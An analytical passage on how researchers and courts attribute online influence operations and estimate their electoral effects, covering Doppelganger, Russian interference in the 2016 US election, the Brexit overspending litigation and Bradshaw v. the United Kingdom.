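Newer methods still perform unevenly. The best version of Silva and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 75 percent of the time, on average. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation, but on one of the Iranian operations it ranked the pair correctly only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. The scores are also not calibrated probabilities, as Silva and colleagues note, so an expert witness could not tell a court that an account with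 a score of 0.01 has a 1 percent chance of being innocent.

If a detector wrongly flagged Archer's ordinary supporters as fake accounts more often than Bell's, it would also make the operation Bell is complaining about look larger than it was. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulated Telegram environment, includes a test for this bias. The test sets each detector's threshold to catch 80 percent of the planted campaign channels, then counts how many ordinary channels of each political perspective the detector wrongly flags.

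### From accounts to an operator

Even a perfectly identified cluster does not reveal who controlled it. Investigators combine several kinds of evidence, most of which outsiders cannot examine.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Login and device data | The same device or internet address served several accounts | The platform, and investigators with legal authority |
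| Domain and hosting records | Which customer rented a website or server, and when | Anyone, for basic registration data; customer files require legal authority |
| Payments | Who paid, or which intermediary handled the money | Banks and currency exchanges; anyone can see Bitcoin transfers, but not the owners' names |
| Leaked or seized documents | Who planned, ordered and billed for the work | Anyone with copies, if they can establish that the files are authentic |
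| Secret intelligence | Orders and conversations inside a government | Usually only the agency and the officials it briefs |

The organisation that runs a network may be different from the one that pays for it. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, MPF (2026), identified about 1,200 partly AI-run accounts on X and assesses that a state actor bought the network from a company in East Asia. Evidence against the company would not by itself prove which state paid it. This problem also matters for the TikTok network in Romania.

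Intelligence agencies in the United States grade their confidence as high, moderate or low, mainly according to the quality of their sources. In a January 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of winning, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. A high-confidence judgment can still be wrong, and the grades do not correspond to legal standards of proof, so a judge cannot treat "high confidence" as "beyond reasonable doubt".

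### Doppelganger

Since 2022, the Russian campaign Doppelganger has copied the websites of news outlets such as *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post* and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. Fake social media accounts and paid advertisements linked to individual articles. Anyone who typed in only the copied site's main address generally saw a blank or error page.

In September 2024, an FBI agent set out the evidence for seizing 32 internet domains in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). The agent attributed the campaign to three Russian organisations: the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company; its sister company Structura; and ANO Dialog. The agent said that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Vladimir Putin's administration, directed all three.

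Technical evidence linked the operation to Russia but not to a particular office. Domain sellers had rented the fake addresses to four customers whose details appeared to be false. Investigators traced cryptocurrency payments to a man who had given an exchange Russian identity documents and logged in only from Russia. He told them in an interview that he moved money for people he did not deal with directly and did not know where it came from.

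Most logins roughly matched Moscow business hours, but Istanbul and Nairobi are in the same time zone. One customer rented domains between 4:22 a.m. and 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, a window too wide to identify a city. The customers also hid their location behind rented servers, in one case using at least three layers of them. The agent considered such layering typical of state-backed work but noted that criminals often use rented servers for the same purpose.

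The evidence for the link to SDA is better. Cookies, the small files that websites store on a device, connected an SDA employee's email address to that of a fake German media brand, which means that the same device had opened both accounts. SDA also had at least 27 translation invoices listing file names that appeared to match headlines on the fake sites. One file was called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the fake *Washington Post* had published an article under a slightly longer version of that title. Outsiders can check such matches if archives have kept copies of the pages.

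The agent relied heavily on notes by SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, to establish the link to the Kremlin. The notes came from at least 20 meetings connected with the presidential administration and refer to a supervisor as "SVK". The agent assessed from the context and the person's role that these initials stand for Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko. This identification is plausible, but it is an inference.

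The government needed only probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the domains were connected to a crime. This standard is lower than any of the three that courts use in election cases. The application was under seal, so SDA could not contest it. The alleged crimes were money laundering and trademark counterfeiting, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any voter had read an article or changed their vote because of one.

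Attribution also took far longer than the few days a challenger like Bell might get to file a complaint. According to SDA's own files, the first countermeasures against the campaign came in September 2022. The European Union sanctioned the company in July 2023, and the American seizures came more than a year later. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels research group, reports that journalists exposed the campaign first and public institutions responded last, probably because of bureaucracy and the need to be careful when blaming a foreign state.

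### What operators say about their own success

The figures in SDA's planning documents are targets and do not show what SDA achieved. One document proposes 200 Twitter accounts, four in each American state, which would gain a million subscribers within a year. Another plans 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany. SDA also kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers it was monitoring in 81 countries. A politician's presence on that list is not evidence of working for Russia.

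Some of the activity is easier to confirm from platform records. Meta's records, which the FBI obtained with a warrant, show Doppelganger pages with names such as "CNN California" and the advertisements they bought. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) uses leaked files from SDA, the contractor, to study the campaign's advertising on Meta, where the platform's records can be used to check SDA's claims.

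The leak became known a few weeks after the FBI affidavit, when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that it had received hacked material from inside the operation. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studied the documents and discusses them in a Lawfare interview (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", Rid argues that the contractors exaggerated their success to the officials who paid them.

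One document in the affidavit lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, from sources including Meta and *The Washington Post*, and presents the attention as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". So SDA could report its own exposure as an achievement. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) examined more than 3,000 leaked documents and found that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that SDA had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

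SDA also tracked public opinion on dashboards and used the trends to judge its effectiveness. Without a comparison group, it could take credit for a shift that the war or energy prices had caused.

A court should therefore trust such files more on some points than on others. An invoice that matches a published article is good evidence of who paid for the work, because the match is hard to explain otherwise, but a contractor's report of its own influence is weak evidence, because the contractor has an incentive to exaggerate to win the next contract. If Bell found a memo in which Archer's contractor claimed to have persuaded 20,000 voters, the judges would need to know how the contractor had counted them.

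### The Breakout Scale

Outside analysts rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, and they usually cannot measure what its audience did afterwards. In 2020, Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network analysis company Graphika, proposed a way to compare operations by how far they spread. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, defines six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
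2. It reaches several platforms within one community, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale helps investigators quickly decide which operations need attention, because they can observe most of these events while a campaign is still running. Nimmo intended it to compare probable impact, but analysts can apply it without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behaviour, as its publisher, Brookings, explains.

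An operation may reach a high category and still lose votes for the candidate it supports. If a newspaper exposed Archer's fake accounts and repeated their claims, the operation could reach Category Four while driving voters towards Bell. Category Six, the highest, is particularly risky as evidence in court because it depends on how the authorities react. If its definition is read literally, the sanctions against SDA would be enough to put Doppelganger in it. Annulling an election would also put the operation in Category Six, so a judge could not use that ranking to justify the annulment.

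The scale can also underrate an operation. In the invented election, an operator who privately persuaded 5,001 of Archer's eventual voters to abandon Bell would have changed the result, even if nothing spread beyond one community on one platform. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. It cites a commercial operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which fake personas promoted clients' political narratives. It proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI systems and how far fake accounts have become part of a community.

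## The United States in 2016: Russian accounts and the search for an effect

Donald Trump won the American presidential election of November 2016 although Hillary Clinton received more votes nationwide. The Electoral College chooses the president, and almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. Trump's leads in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin added up to about 78,000 votes, and Clinton would have become president if she had won all three states. Two Russian organisations had tried to damage her campaign. Twitter later identified many of the accounts that one of them ran, so researchers could check which voters had received the posts and whether those voters had changed their minds.

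### Two Russian operations

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. In July 2016 more than 80 of them were working on the United States. In *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson (2019) describes how the employees wrote for different audiences. They invited Christians to "like" a post if they wanted Jesus to beat Clinton in a boxing match, and told Black users that nobody represented them and that they should not vote. Some fake advertisements urged Clinton's supporters to avoid the queues by voting by text message or tweet, neither of which is possible.

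The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, which runs Clinton's party, and from her campaign chairman, John Podesta. It released them through a website called DCLeaks, an invented hacker called Guccifer 2.0, and WikiLeaks. American intelligence agencies found no evident forgeries in the WikiLeaks material, according to ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). The emails therefore appear to have been genuine, but the GRU hid the fact that it had supplied them.

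Robert Mueller, a special counsel at the Justice Department, obtained indictments over both operations in 2018. The February indictment accused the IRA of conspiring to defraud the United States and included charges of fraud and identity theft. In July he charged GRU officers with the hacking. None of the alleged offences required proof that a voter had switched candidates. Mueller (2019), in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election*, traced the IRA's funding to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and his company Concord, and followed the stolen files from the Democrats' networks to WikiLeaks. He did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with the Russian government, and he did not estimate how many votes either operation had changed.

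Russian hackers also targeted state and local election systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) reports no evidence that anyone changed votes or manipulated voting machines, but that finding covers only the vote count, not whether online influence affected how people voted.

### What the official reviews examined

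The intelligence agencies' assessment of January 2017 did not judge the effect on the result either. It concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and denigrate Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Trump. In 2025, officials reopened the argument about whether he had aspired to help Trump.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) criticises how the agencies worked. The main authors had to write their draft in under a week and then settle the text with colleagues at other agencies in under two days. The claim that Putin "aspired" to help Trump win relied heavily on a single secret report, which in the reviewers' view did not justify the high confidence that the CIA and the FBI expressed. Agency heads also insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set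 of unsubstantiated allegations about Trump. The reviewers still considered the assessment as a whole defensible and thought the evidence for Putin's other two aims was strong.

A month later the government declassified a 46-page report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee. According to the Daily Herald, the report disputes that Putin preferred Trump at all. The committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) explains that the staff had set out to check whether the raw intelligence supported the agencies' judgments. An earlier bipartisan review by the Senate Intelligence Committee had found the assessment coherent and well constructed.

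None of these reviews can establish whether Russia changed the result. Whatever outcome Putin wanted, the stolen emails could have made Clinton lose, or the whole effort could have changed no votes.

### The survey of 1,496 Twitter users

The most direct evidence on votes comes from Gregory Eady and colleagues, in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users, who agreed to share their account names, in three waves between April and late October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for posts that Twitter had since attributed to the IRA. They could not see which posts anyone read, so "exposure" means a post was available in someone's feed.

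About 63 percent of the respondents had at least one IRA post in their feeds. The same share of the 51 million American adults on Twitter would be about 32 million people. But 1 percent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of four IRA posts a day (the median was zero), compared with an average of 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

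Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats and independents, so the people with the most exposure were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

Eady and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing each person's views before and after exposure. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same during a campaign, such as age or upbringing, but not of things that change. Someone who warmed to Trump over the summer might have started following pro-Trump accounts that retweeted the IRA, and would then appear to have been persuaded by the IRA. This kind of error would usually exaggerate an effect, so it does not easily explain why the researchers found none.

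The survey measured respondents' ideology and their positions on eight issues, including a border wall and Trump's proposed ban on Muslims entering the country. It also measured how far apart respondents thought the candidates were. Neither the number of IRA posts in respondents' feeds nor the presence of at least one was associated with a shift towards Trump's positions or with a belief that the candidates were further apart.

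To measure effects on voting, the researchers recorded whether people who had preferred Clinton in April voted for Trump, and the reverse. A broader measure also counted people who left their first choice for a minor candidate or did not vote. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, and the broader measure gave a drop of 0.4 points. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

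### The survey of partisans in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a different period and a closer form of contact. Their 1,239 participants were Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov surveyed them in October and November 2017 for an unrelated experiment. Twitter later gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts, many of them not public.

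Nineteen percent of the participants had interacted with an IRA account. The researchers counted liking or retweeting its posts, following it, or following someone who mentioned it as interaction. To estimate an effect, they needed people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys. They found only 44 and compared them with 1,106 people who had not interacted with one.

The six outcomes were:

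- how warmly participants felt about the other party;
- how they would feel about having its supporters as colleagues or in-laws;
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative;
- their answers to ten political statements;
- how many political accounts they followed;
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side.

Contact with the IRA had no significant effect on any of the outcomes. The researchers then used earlier and later YouGov surveys to extend the period to February 2016 through April 2018. This gave them 213 people with at least one interaction, including 67 with three or more, but only one outcome to test, the scale from liberal to conservative. They again found no significant effect.

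The participants most likely to interact with IRA accounts mainly followed accounts on their own political side, were very interested in politics and used Twitter often. Bail and colleagues suggest that these people were already too polarised for the IRA to polarise them much further. Even among participants who interacted with IRA accounts, those accounts made up only about 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

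### What these surveys could miss

Neither team had data from Facebook or Instagram. In 2016, about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as used Twitter, and Facebook estimated that 126 million people could have seen Russian content on its platform over two years. Like Twitter's figure of 32 million, that estimate is weak evidence of persuasion, but neither team measured this audience. Facebook also let the IRA choose whom to target. According to Jamieson, 28 of the 40 IRA advertisements that appeared more than 10,000 times in October 2016 were aimed at Black users. If the operation kept some Black voters in Detroit or Milwaukee from voting, the effect might be almost undetectable in a national sample of Twitter users.

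If the sample of 1,496 mirrored the population, about 130 of its members lived in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump's combined lead in those states was roughly 0.5 percent of the votes, which is equivalent to less than one person out of 130.

The surveys are also poorly suited to detecting effects that spread through the news. Suppose coverage of the stolen emails turned 1 percent of all voters against Clinton. People with and without IRA posts in their feeds would have moved by the same amount, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the shift. Eady and colleagues say that their results do not concern hacking. They also suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, and so to weaken trust in later elections.

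The economists Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) took another approach to the problem in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. They found that IRA employees' English-language tweeting fell by about 35 percent on Russian public holidays. Most Americans do not observe these holidays, so any change in American politics on the same days might be due to the drop in tweeting. On the betting site PredictIt, the implied chance of a Republican victory in 2016 was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays than on nearby days.

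This is the best statistical evidence that the accounts mattered, but it is weak. Betting odds measure traders' expectations, not votes. The estimate is based on 15 holidays, the last of which was 12 June 2016, almost five months before the election. Russia has no public holidays between then and early November, and the betting data for 4 November were incomplete, so the odds cannot show what the IRA achieved in the autumn. Almond and colleagues also found no detectable holiday effect on early odds for the 2020 election.

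### Jamieson's case that Russia probably decided it

Jamieson argued in her 2018 book *Cyberwar* that Russian interference probably did elect Trump. Most of her argument concerns the stolen emails, which the Twitter surveys did not examine. It has six premises:

1. As election day approached, up to one prospective voter in eight had not chosen a candidate.
2. News coverage affects which subjects undecided voters consider, and a candidate who receives more negative coverage than the opponent tends to lose support.
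3. The stolen emails made the coverage in October worse for Clinton.
4. Journalists used them to write questions for the second and third televised debates.
5. IRA accounts spread the same themes among groups Trump needed, and discouraged groups Clinton needed.
6. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the election.

The strongest evidence concerns news coverage. At 3 p.m. on 7 October, the US government announced that Russia was behind the email thefts. About an hour later, *The Washington Post* published a recording, made for the television programme *Access Hollywood*, in which Trump boasted about grabbing women. At 4:32, WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. Reporters turned to the emails, and the announcement about Russia largely disappeared from the news. American searches for "WikiLeaks" remained high after interest in the recording had faded. Clinton's coverage also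 became more negative before 28 October, when the FBI director, James Comey, revealed that the FBI had reopened its investigation into her use of email. Jamieson uses that timing to separate the leaks' effect on coverage from that of Comey's announcement, but it cannot separate their effects on votes, because most people voted after both.

Jamieson has survey evidence about the debates. In a CNN interview partly transcribed in Crooks and Liars' *Expert* (2018), she says that reporters took leaked passages out of context in their questions. Afterwards, debate viewers differed from non-viewers in whether they thought Clinton said one thing and did another. The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups may have differed for other reasons, since people who watch debates are unlike people who don't, and viewers also heard 90 minutes of other material. The comparison also doesn't show whether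 any loss of trust in Clinton changed votes.

The weakest step is from coverage to votes. Jamieson cites agenda-setting research in which the correlation between the issues that dominate the news and the issues audiences consider important averages 0.51. That correlation is substantial, but it concerns what people think about, not whom they vote for. Her own research on the 2000 and 2008 elections connects negative coverage to lost support more directly, but her 2019 paper does not use it to estimate how many votes Clinton lost because of the October coverage.

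She also needs to establish what reporters would have covered if no emails had been stolen. Clinton's use of a private email server as secretary of state was already a major story. Her hypothetical instead adds a second theft. To show how unbalanced the campaign was, she imagines that someone had also stolen and published Donald Trump Jr.'s emails, which would have revealed his contacts with Russians.

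The margin is much less contentious, although the figure of 78,000 is easy to misread. It is the sum of Trump's leads in three states, so Clinton needed that many extra votes if they came from people who had stayed at home or chosen a minor candidate. If they came from Trump voters, about 39,000 would have been enough, provided they were in the right states. An extra 78,000 votes in Pennsylvania alone would not have made her president.

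A reviewer of *Cyberwar* in the New York Journal of Books raises a different objection. When so few votes decide an election, many other causes could equally be said to have decided it. That is a good reason not to say that Trump won simply because of Russia, and the reviewer notes that Jamieson does not say so. But it does not refute her conclusion, because if Clinton would have won without the leaks, the leaks changed the result, even if she would also have won without Comey's announcement or with a better campaign in Wisconsin.

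Jamieson concedes that she cannot prove the case. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that illegal Russian activity was more than enough to account for the small margin. In an interview with PBS, however, she called the case "tentative" because she did not know whether the IRA had reached the right voters in the three states. She told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2018) that the platforms should disclose whether the targeted groups had received the material. This is a fair demand, since only the companies had the records. But her evidence is incomplete without them, and a court hearing a claim like Bell's would normally hold that against the challenger.

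### "No effect was found" and "there was no effect"

A study can find no effect because none exists or because the sample is too small to show it. The main analysis by Bail and colleagues, with its group of only 44 people, illustrates the second possibility. A simple comparison between 44 people and 1,106 has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary), and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Political advertising usually has much smaller effects. One large field experiment on issue advertisements, which Eady and colleagues cite, found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations.

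To say that there was no meaningful effect, researchers have to show that their data rule out effects large enough to matter. Eady and colleagues attempted this with equivalence tests, which check whether the data are inconsistent with effects larger than a chosen size. For 17 of the 18 measures of political views, they could reject effects above 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes large changes of opinion but not small ones, which can decide a close election.

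The 90 percent interval for vote choice ran from a shift of 1.15 percentage points towards Clinton to one of 0.78 points towards Trump. The researchers compared the upper end with Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest victory, although he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. The comparison also needs adjusting, because a switched vote changes the lead by two votes and only about 21 percent of adults used Twitter. A shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users would change the lead among them by 1.56 points, or by about 0.33 points across the whole electorate. An effect at the top of the range could therefore have decided Michigan, but it would have covered less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin, and Clinton needed both states.

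This calculation assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, that the effect was equal in every state and that it did not spread to people off the platform. If those assumptions are roughly right, the IRA's tweets probably did not elect Trump. The evidence does not support the same conclusion about its Facebook pages. Neither survey team tested whether the stolen emails had an effect, so it would be wrong to cite these surveys as finding none.

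## The United Kingdom: the Brexit referendum and the duty to investigate

In the referendum of 23 June 2016, British voters chose to leave the European Union by 17,410,742 votes to 16,141,241, a margin of 1,269,501. Remain would have won if 634,751 Leave voters had switched sides. Two groups later went to court over unlawful or foreign influence on British votes. In *Wilson*, four British citizens living abroad argued that illegal campaign spending had invalidated the referendum, and a professor estimated for them how many votes the spending had changed. In *Bradshaw*, three members of Parliament argued that the government had a duty to find out what Russia had done, but they did not try to overturn any result.

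### Illegal spending by Leave campaigners

Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, could legally spend £7 million. According to the High Court judgment in *Wilson and Others v The Prime Minister and Others* (Ouseley, 2018), the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance, found two years after the vote that Vote Leave had worked to a common plan with a smaller group, BeLeave. Vote Leave should therefore have declared about £675,000 that BeLeave spent with Aggregate IQ, a data analytics company. That money put Vote Leave about £450,000 over its limit. The Commission applied the criminal standard of proof and imposed fines. It also found that another group, Leave.EU, had exceeded its limit by more than 10 percent.

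Vote Leave campaigned openly, unlike the Internet Research Agency, but the claimants faced the same problem as anyone who blames an influence operation for a result. They had to connect a known amount of unlawful online activity to a number of votes. According to the later Court of Appeal judgment, *Wilson & Ors, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister* (Hickinbottom, 2019), Remain campaigners reported spending £19.3 million and Leave campaigners £13.3 million. Vote Leave's excess spending equals only about 1.4 percent of that total. As Hickinbottom points out, exceeding the legal limit is an offence even though the other side spent more.

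The claimants also had no statute to rely on. Under English law, a court can void a constituency election over such offences, sometimes without proof that they affected the result. Parliament had not extended those rules to the referendum, which was legally only advisory. The claimants therefore argued that the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, applied instead. They asked the court to declare the referendum result invalid and to quash the notice of withdrawal that Prime Minister Theresa May had sent to the EU in March 2017.

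### Howard's estimate of 800,000 votes

A week before the hearing, the claimants produced a report by Philip Howard, then director of the Oxford Internet Institute, who considered it "very likely" that the overspending had changed the result. The claimants' press release, ResponseSource's *Illegal Vote Leave advertising overspend on Facebook altered EU referendum result*, explains that Vote Leave passed its limit on the afternoon of 21 June and should then have stopped advertising online. It gained two extra days of advertising while many people were still deciding. Surveys suggested that 20 to 30 percent of voters make up or change their minds in the last week, half of them on voting day.

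The statistician Anthony Masters sets out the calculation in a *Spectator* article. According to Masters, in *Did Vote Leave's overspending win the referendum for Brexit?*, it has three steps:

1. About 80 million Facebook users saw Vote Leave's advertisements during the period of excess spending.
2. Ten percent of them clicked.
3. Ten percent of those who clicked switched their vote.

Multiplying these figures gives 800,000 switched votes, about a quarter more than Remain needed. (The Court of Appeal judgment gives Howard's conversion rate as 0.1 percent, but that would produce only 80,000. The two steps together amount to 1 percent.)

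The first figure is impossible, since it exceeds the population of the United Kingdom. Masters thinks that Howard added up the people reached each day, so that someone who saw the advertisements on five days counted as five people. The total also included posts that users had shared for free, which cannot count as overspending. About 46 million people could vote, and about 55 percent of British people used Facebook, so the advertisements could have reached at most about 25.6 million voters. If the two rates stay the same, the estimate falls to 256,000, well short of 634,751.

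The click rate is harder to judge. Masters cites an estimate that British users clicked on about 0.5 percent of digital advertisements in 2016, but that is a rate per view, and Howard's is a rate per person. Someone who saw 20 advertisements, with a 0.5 percent chance of clicking on each, would have an almost 10 percent chance of clicking at least once. So Howard's rate is conceivable if each person saw many advertisements, but he could not then also count repeated views as extra people in the first step.

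Howard's last assumption has the least support. Vote Leave used Facebook data to find sympathisers as well as people it might persuade, and a sympathiser who clicked was probably going to vote Leave anyway. For 800,000 people to switch, the advertisements would have had to convert 3.1 percent of all voters on Facebook within days. Masters compares this with a prominent social media banner that encouraged Americans to vote in 2012 and raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points. He also found a more cautious formula in Howard's 2005 book, in which 1 percent of people click, 10 percent of those believe what they read, and 10 percent of the believers act.

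| Assumptions | Switched votes |
|---|---|
| Howard's report: 80 million people, 10 percent click, 10 percent of those switch | 800,000 |
| 25.6 million people, with Howard's other rates | 256,000 |
| 25.6 million people, 0.5 percent click, 10 percent of those switch | 12,800 |
| 25.6 million people, with the formula from Howard's 2005 book | 2,560 |
| Needed to reverse the result | 634,751 |

Howard also treated every convert as a former Remain voter, but the late deciders in his argument include people who had no firm preference or might not have voted at all. If all 800,000 had been people who would otherwise have stayed at home, Leave would still have won by 469,501 without them. The journalist James Ball, a Remain supporter, adds in *We Remainers need to stop trying to convince ourselves the referendum was stolen* that Howard ignored Remain's advertising in the same period and did little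 to separate the advertising that the overspend paid for from the rest.

That separation depends on what Vote Leave would have done if it had obeyed the law. Howard assumed that it would have run out of money on 21 June and stopped campaigning online. This is possible, since the official Remain campaign stopped its digital advertising on the last day because it had reached its limit. But a campaign that knew it had only £7 million could have spent less earlier, on leaflets for example, and kept its Facebook advertisements for the final two days. The unlawful money would then have changed the result only if the activity that Vote Leave would have cut instead had won enough votes to do so.

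### Why the courts rejected the claim

Claimants in this kind of case need the court's permission to proceed, which requires an arguable case. Ouseley refused permission in December 2018 because the claim was too late and had no merit.

The claimants had filed in August 2018, more than two years after the vote, and said they had needed to wait for the Electoral Commission's findings. Ouseley answered that the press had reported Vote Leave's payments to BeLeave's founder, Darren Grimes, in August 2016, and that the claimants had waited another three months after the Commission's first adverse report. By the time they filed, Britain had been negotiating its departure for well over a year, and businesses and individuals had spent money preparing for it.

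On the merits, Ouseley held that the legal authority for withdrawal came from a 2017 Act of Parliament, not from the referendum. He thought it very unlikely that the common law allowed a court to void a referendum. If it did, the claimants would need at least "soundly based grounds for believing that the outcome would have been different". This test is stricter than the statutory one for constituency elections, which requires only a reasonable supposition that the result was affected.

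Ouseley refused to admit Howard's report because the government had had no fair chance to answer it, and said it would have carried no weight anyway. He called the treatment of 80 million Facebook users as voters "palpable nonsense". He also objected that Howard had ignored the possibility that people might not vote, and everything else that influences a person's choice.

In the Court of Appeal, the claimants no longer relied on Howard. They argued mainly that the offences made the referendum unlawful, whatever effect they had on the result. Their only evidence of an effect was the size of the overspend and the fact that the result would have been reversed if about 600,000 voters had switched sides. Hickinbottom replied that these two facts did not make a different result probable, and the court refused permission to appeal.

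Hickinbottom also said that a court could not act on findings of misconduct until they were final, and Vote Leave was still appealing against the Commission's findings. Given the ruling on delay, challengers who sue promptly will probably do so before the regulator has finished its work, while those who wait for it risk being too late. Ouseley accepted that time limits may put some official acts beyond challenge, leaving only the option of pursuing the people who broke the rules.

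### The Russia report and "no evidence"

While *Wilson* was in the courts, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, was examining Russian activity in Britain. The committee finished its report in October 2019, but the report did not appear until July 2020, seven months after a general election. The European Court of Human Rights quoted the report's main findings in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025).

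The committee wanted to know whether Russia had deliberately tried to influence the referendum. It did not try to measure Russia's effect on the vote, which it considered difficult or impossible to assess. The government's written evidence suggested that ministers "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference", and the committee had received no assessment made after the referendum. American agencies had produced an assessment within two months of the 2016 presidential election, and the committee asked for a British equivalent with a public summary.

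Part of the problem was that responsibility was unclear. The intelligence agencies told the committee that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was in charge of dealing with disinformation campaigns. The department replied that it worked largely on policy and did not assess what hostile states were doing.

The government answered in July 2020 that it had seen "no evidence of successful interference in the EU Referendum". It considered a retrospective assessment unnecessary because the agencies regularly reviewed such threats. In the same response, it said that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked government documents online.

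A lack of evidence means little if nobody has looked for any. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that Russia ran a large covert campaign during the referendum. If a thorough investigation would have an 80 percent chance of uncovering such a campaign, and it finds nothing, the probability drops to about 5 percent. If nobody investigates, and evidence would have only a 5 percent chance of surfacing on its own, the probability stays at about 19 percent when none appears. Regular threat assessments fall somewhere between these cases, but the government did not explain how likely they were to reveal a past operation.

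The word "successful" further weakens the answer. The House of Commons committee overseeing the culture department had already asked the minister, Jeremy Wright, what the word meant. He replied that nothing had persuaded the government that Russia had materially affected how people voted, though Russia had tried. The government could therefore give the same answer however large the attempt was, as long as nobody had measured its effect on votes.

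The House of Commons committee cited researchers who had counted 261 anti-EU articles among the most shared referendum coverage from RT, Sputnik and other Kremlin-aligned media. The articles had 134 million "potential impressions" on social media, compared with 33 million for content from Vote Leave's website. Potential impressions are even weaker evidence of exposure than views are, and RT and Sputnik are Russian state outlets, not fake British accounts. The figures do not suggest that Russia decided the referendum, but they were a good reason to find out what else it had done. An investigation like the American one would not have shown how many votes changed either, but it could have established whether there was a covert operation and who ran it.

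### *Bradshaw*: can a court make a government look?

Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, all elected to Parliament in 2019, asked the English courts to review the prime minister's refusal to order an independent investigation. The courts refused permission in 2021. One judge reasoned that there was no evidence of Russian activity affecting any election, and that a public inquiry could not fill a gap in the evidence because it would lack the powers of the police and intelligence agencies.

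The three then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They relied on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to hold free elections to the legislature. They argued that Britain had failed to investigate credible allegations and lacked an effective system for protecting its elections. The government pointed out that nobody had shown that a result had been altered. The applicants replied that the government could not rely on the lack of evidence, because their complaint was that it had failed to look for any.

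The court partly agreed with the applicants about the law, accepting for the first time that a state may have to protect its voters from foreign interference. This duty arises if there is a real risk that a hostile state will curtail voters' rights so severely that it impairs their "very essence", which the court defines as the free expression of the people's opinion in choosing a legislature. An applicant does not have to prove that interference changed a result. But the court did not say how many voters an operation would have to reach, or what it would have to do to them, to create such a risk.

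The judges rejected a separate duty to investigate like the one that applies to killings and torture. A government that ignores credible allegations could still violate the Convention, but only if the failure is flagrant and prevents it from protecting voters. An investigation is meant to help the government understand a threat and prepare for it, and does not have to establish whether an earlier result was sound.

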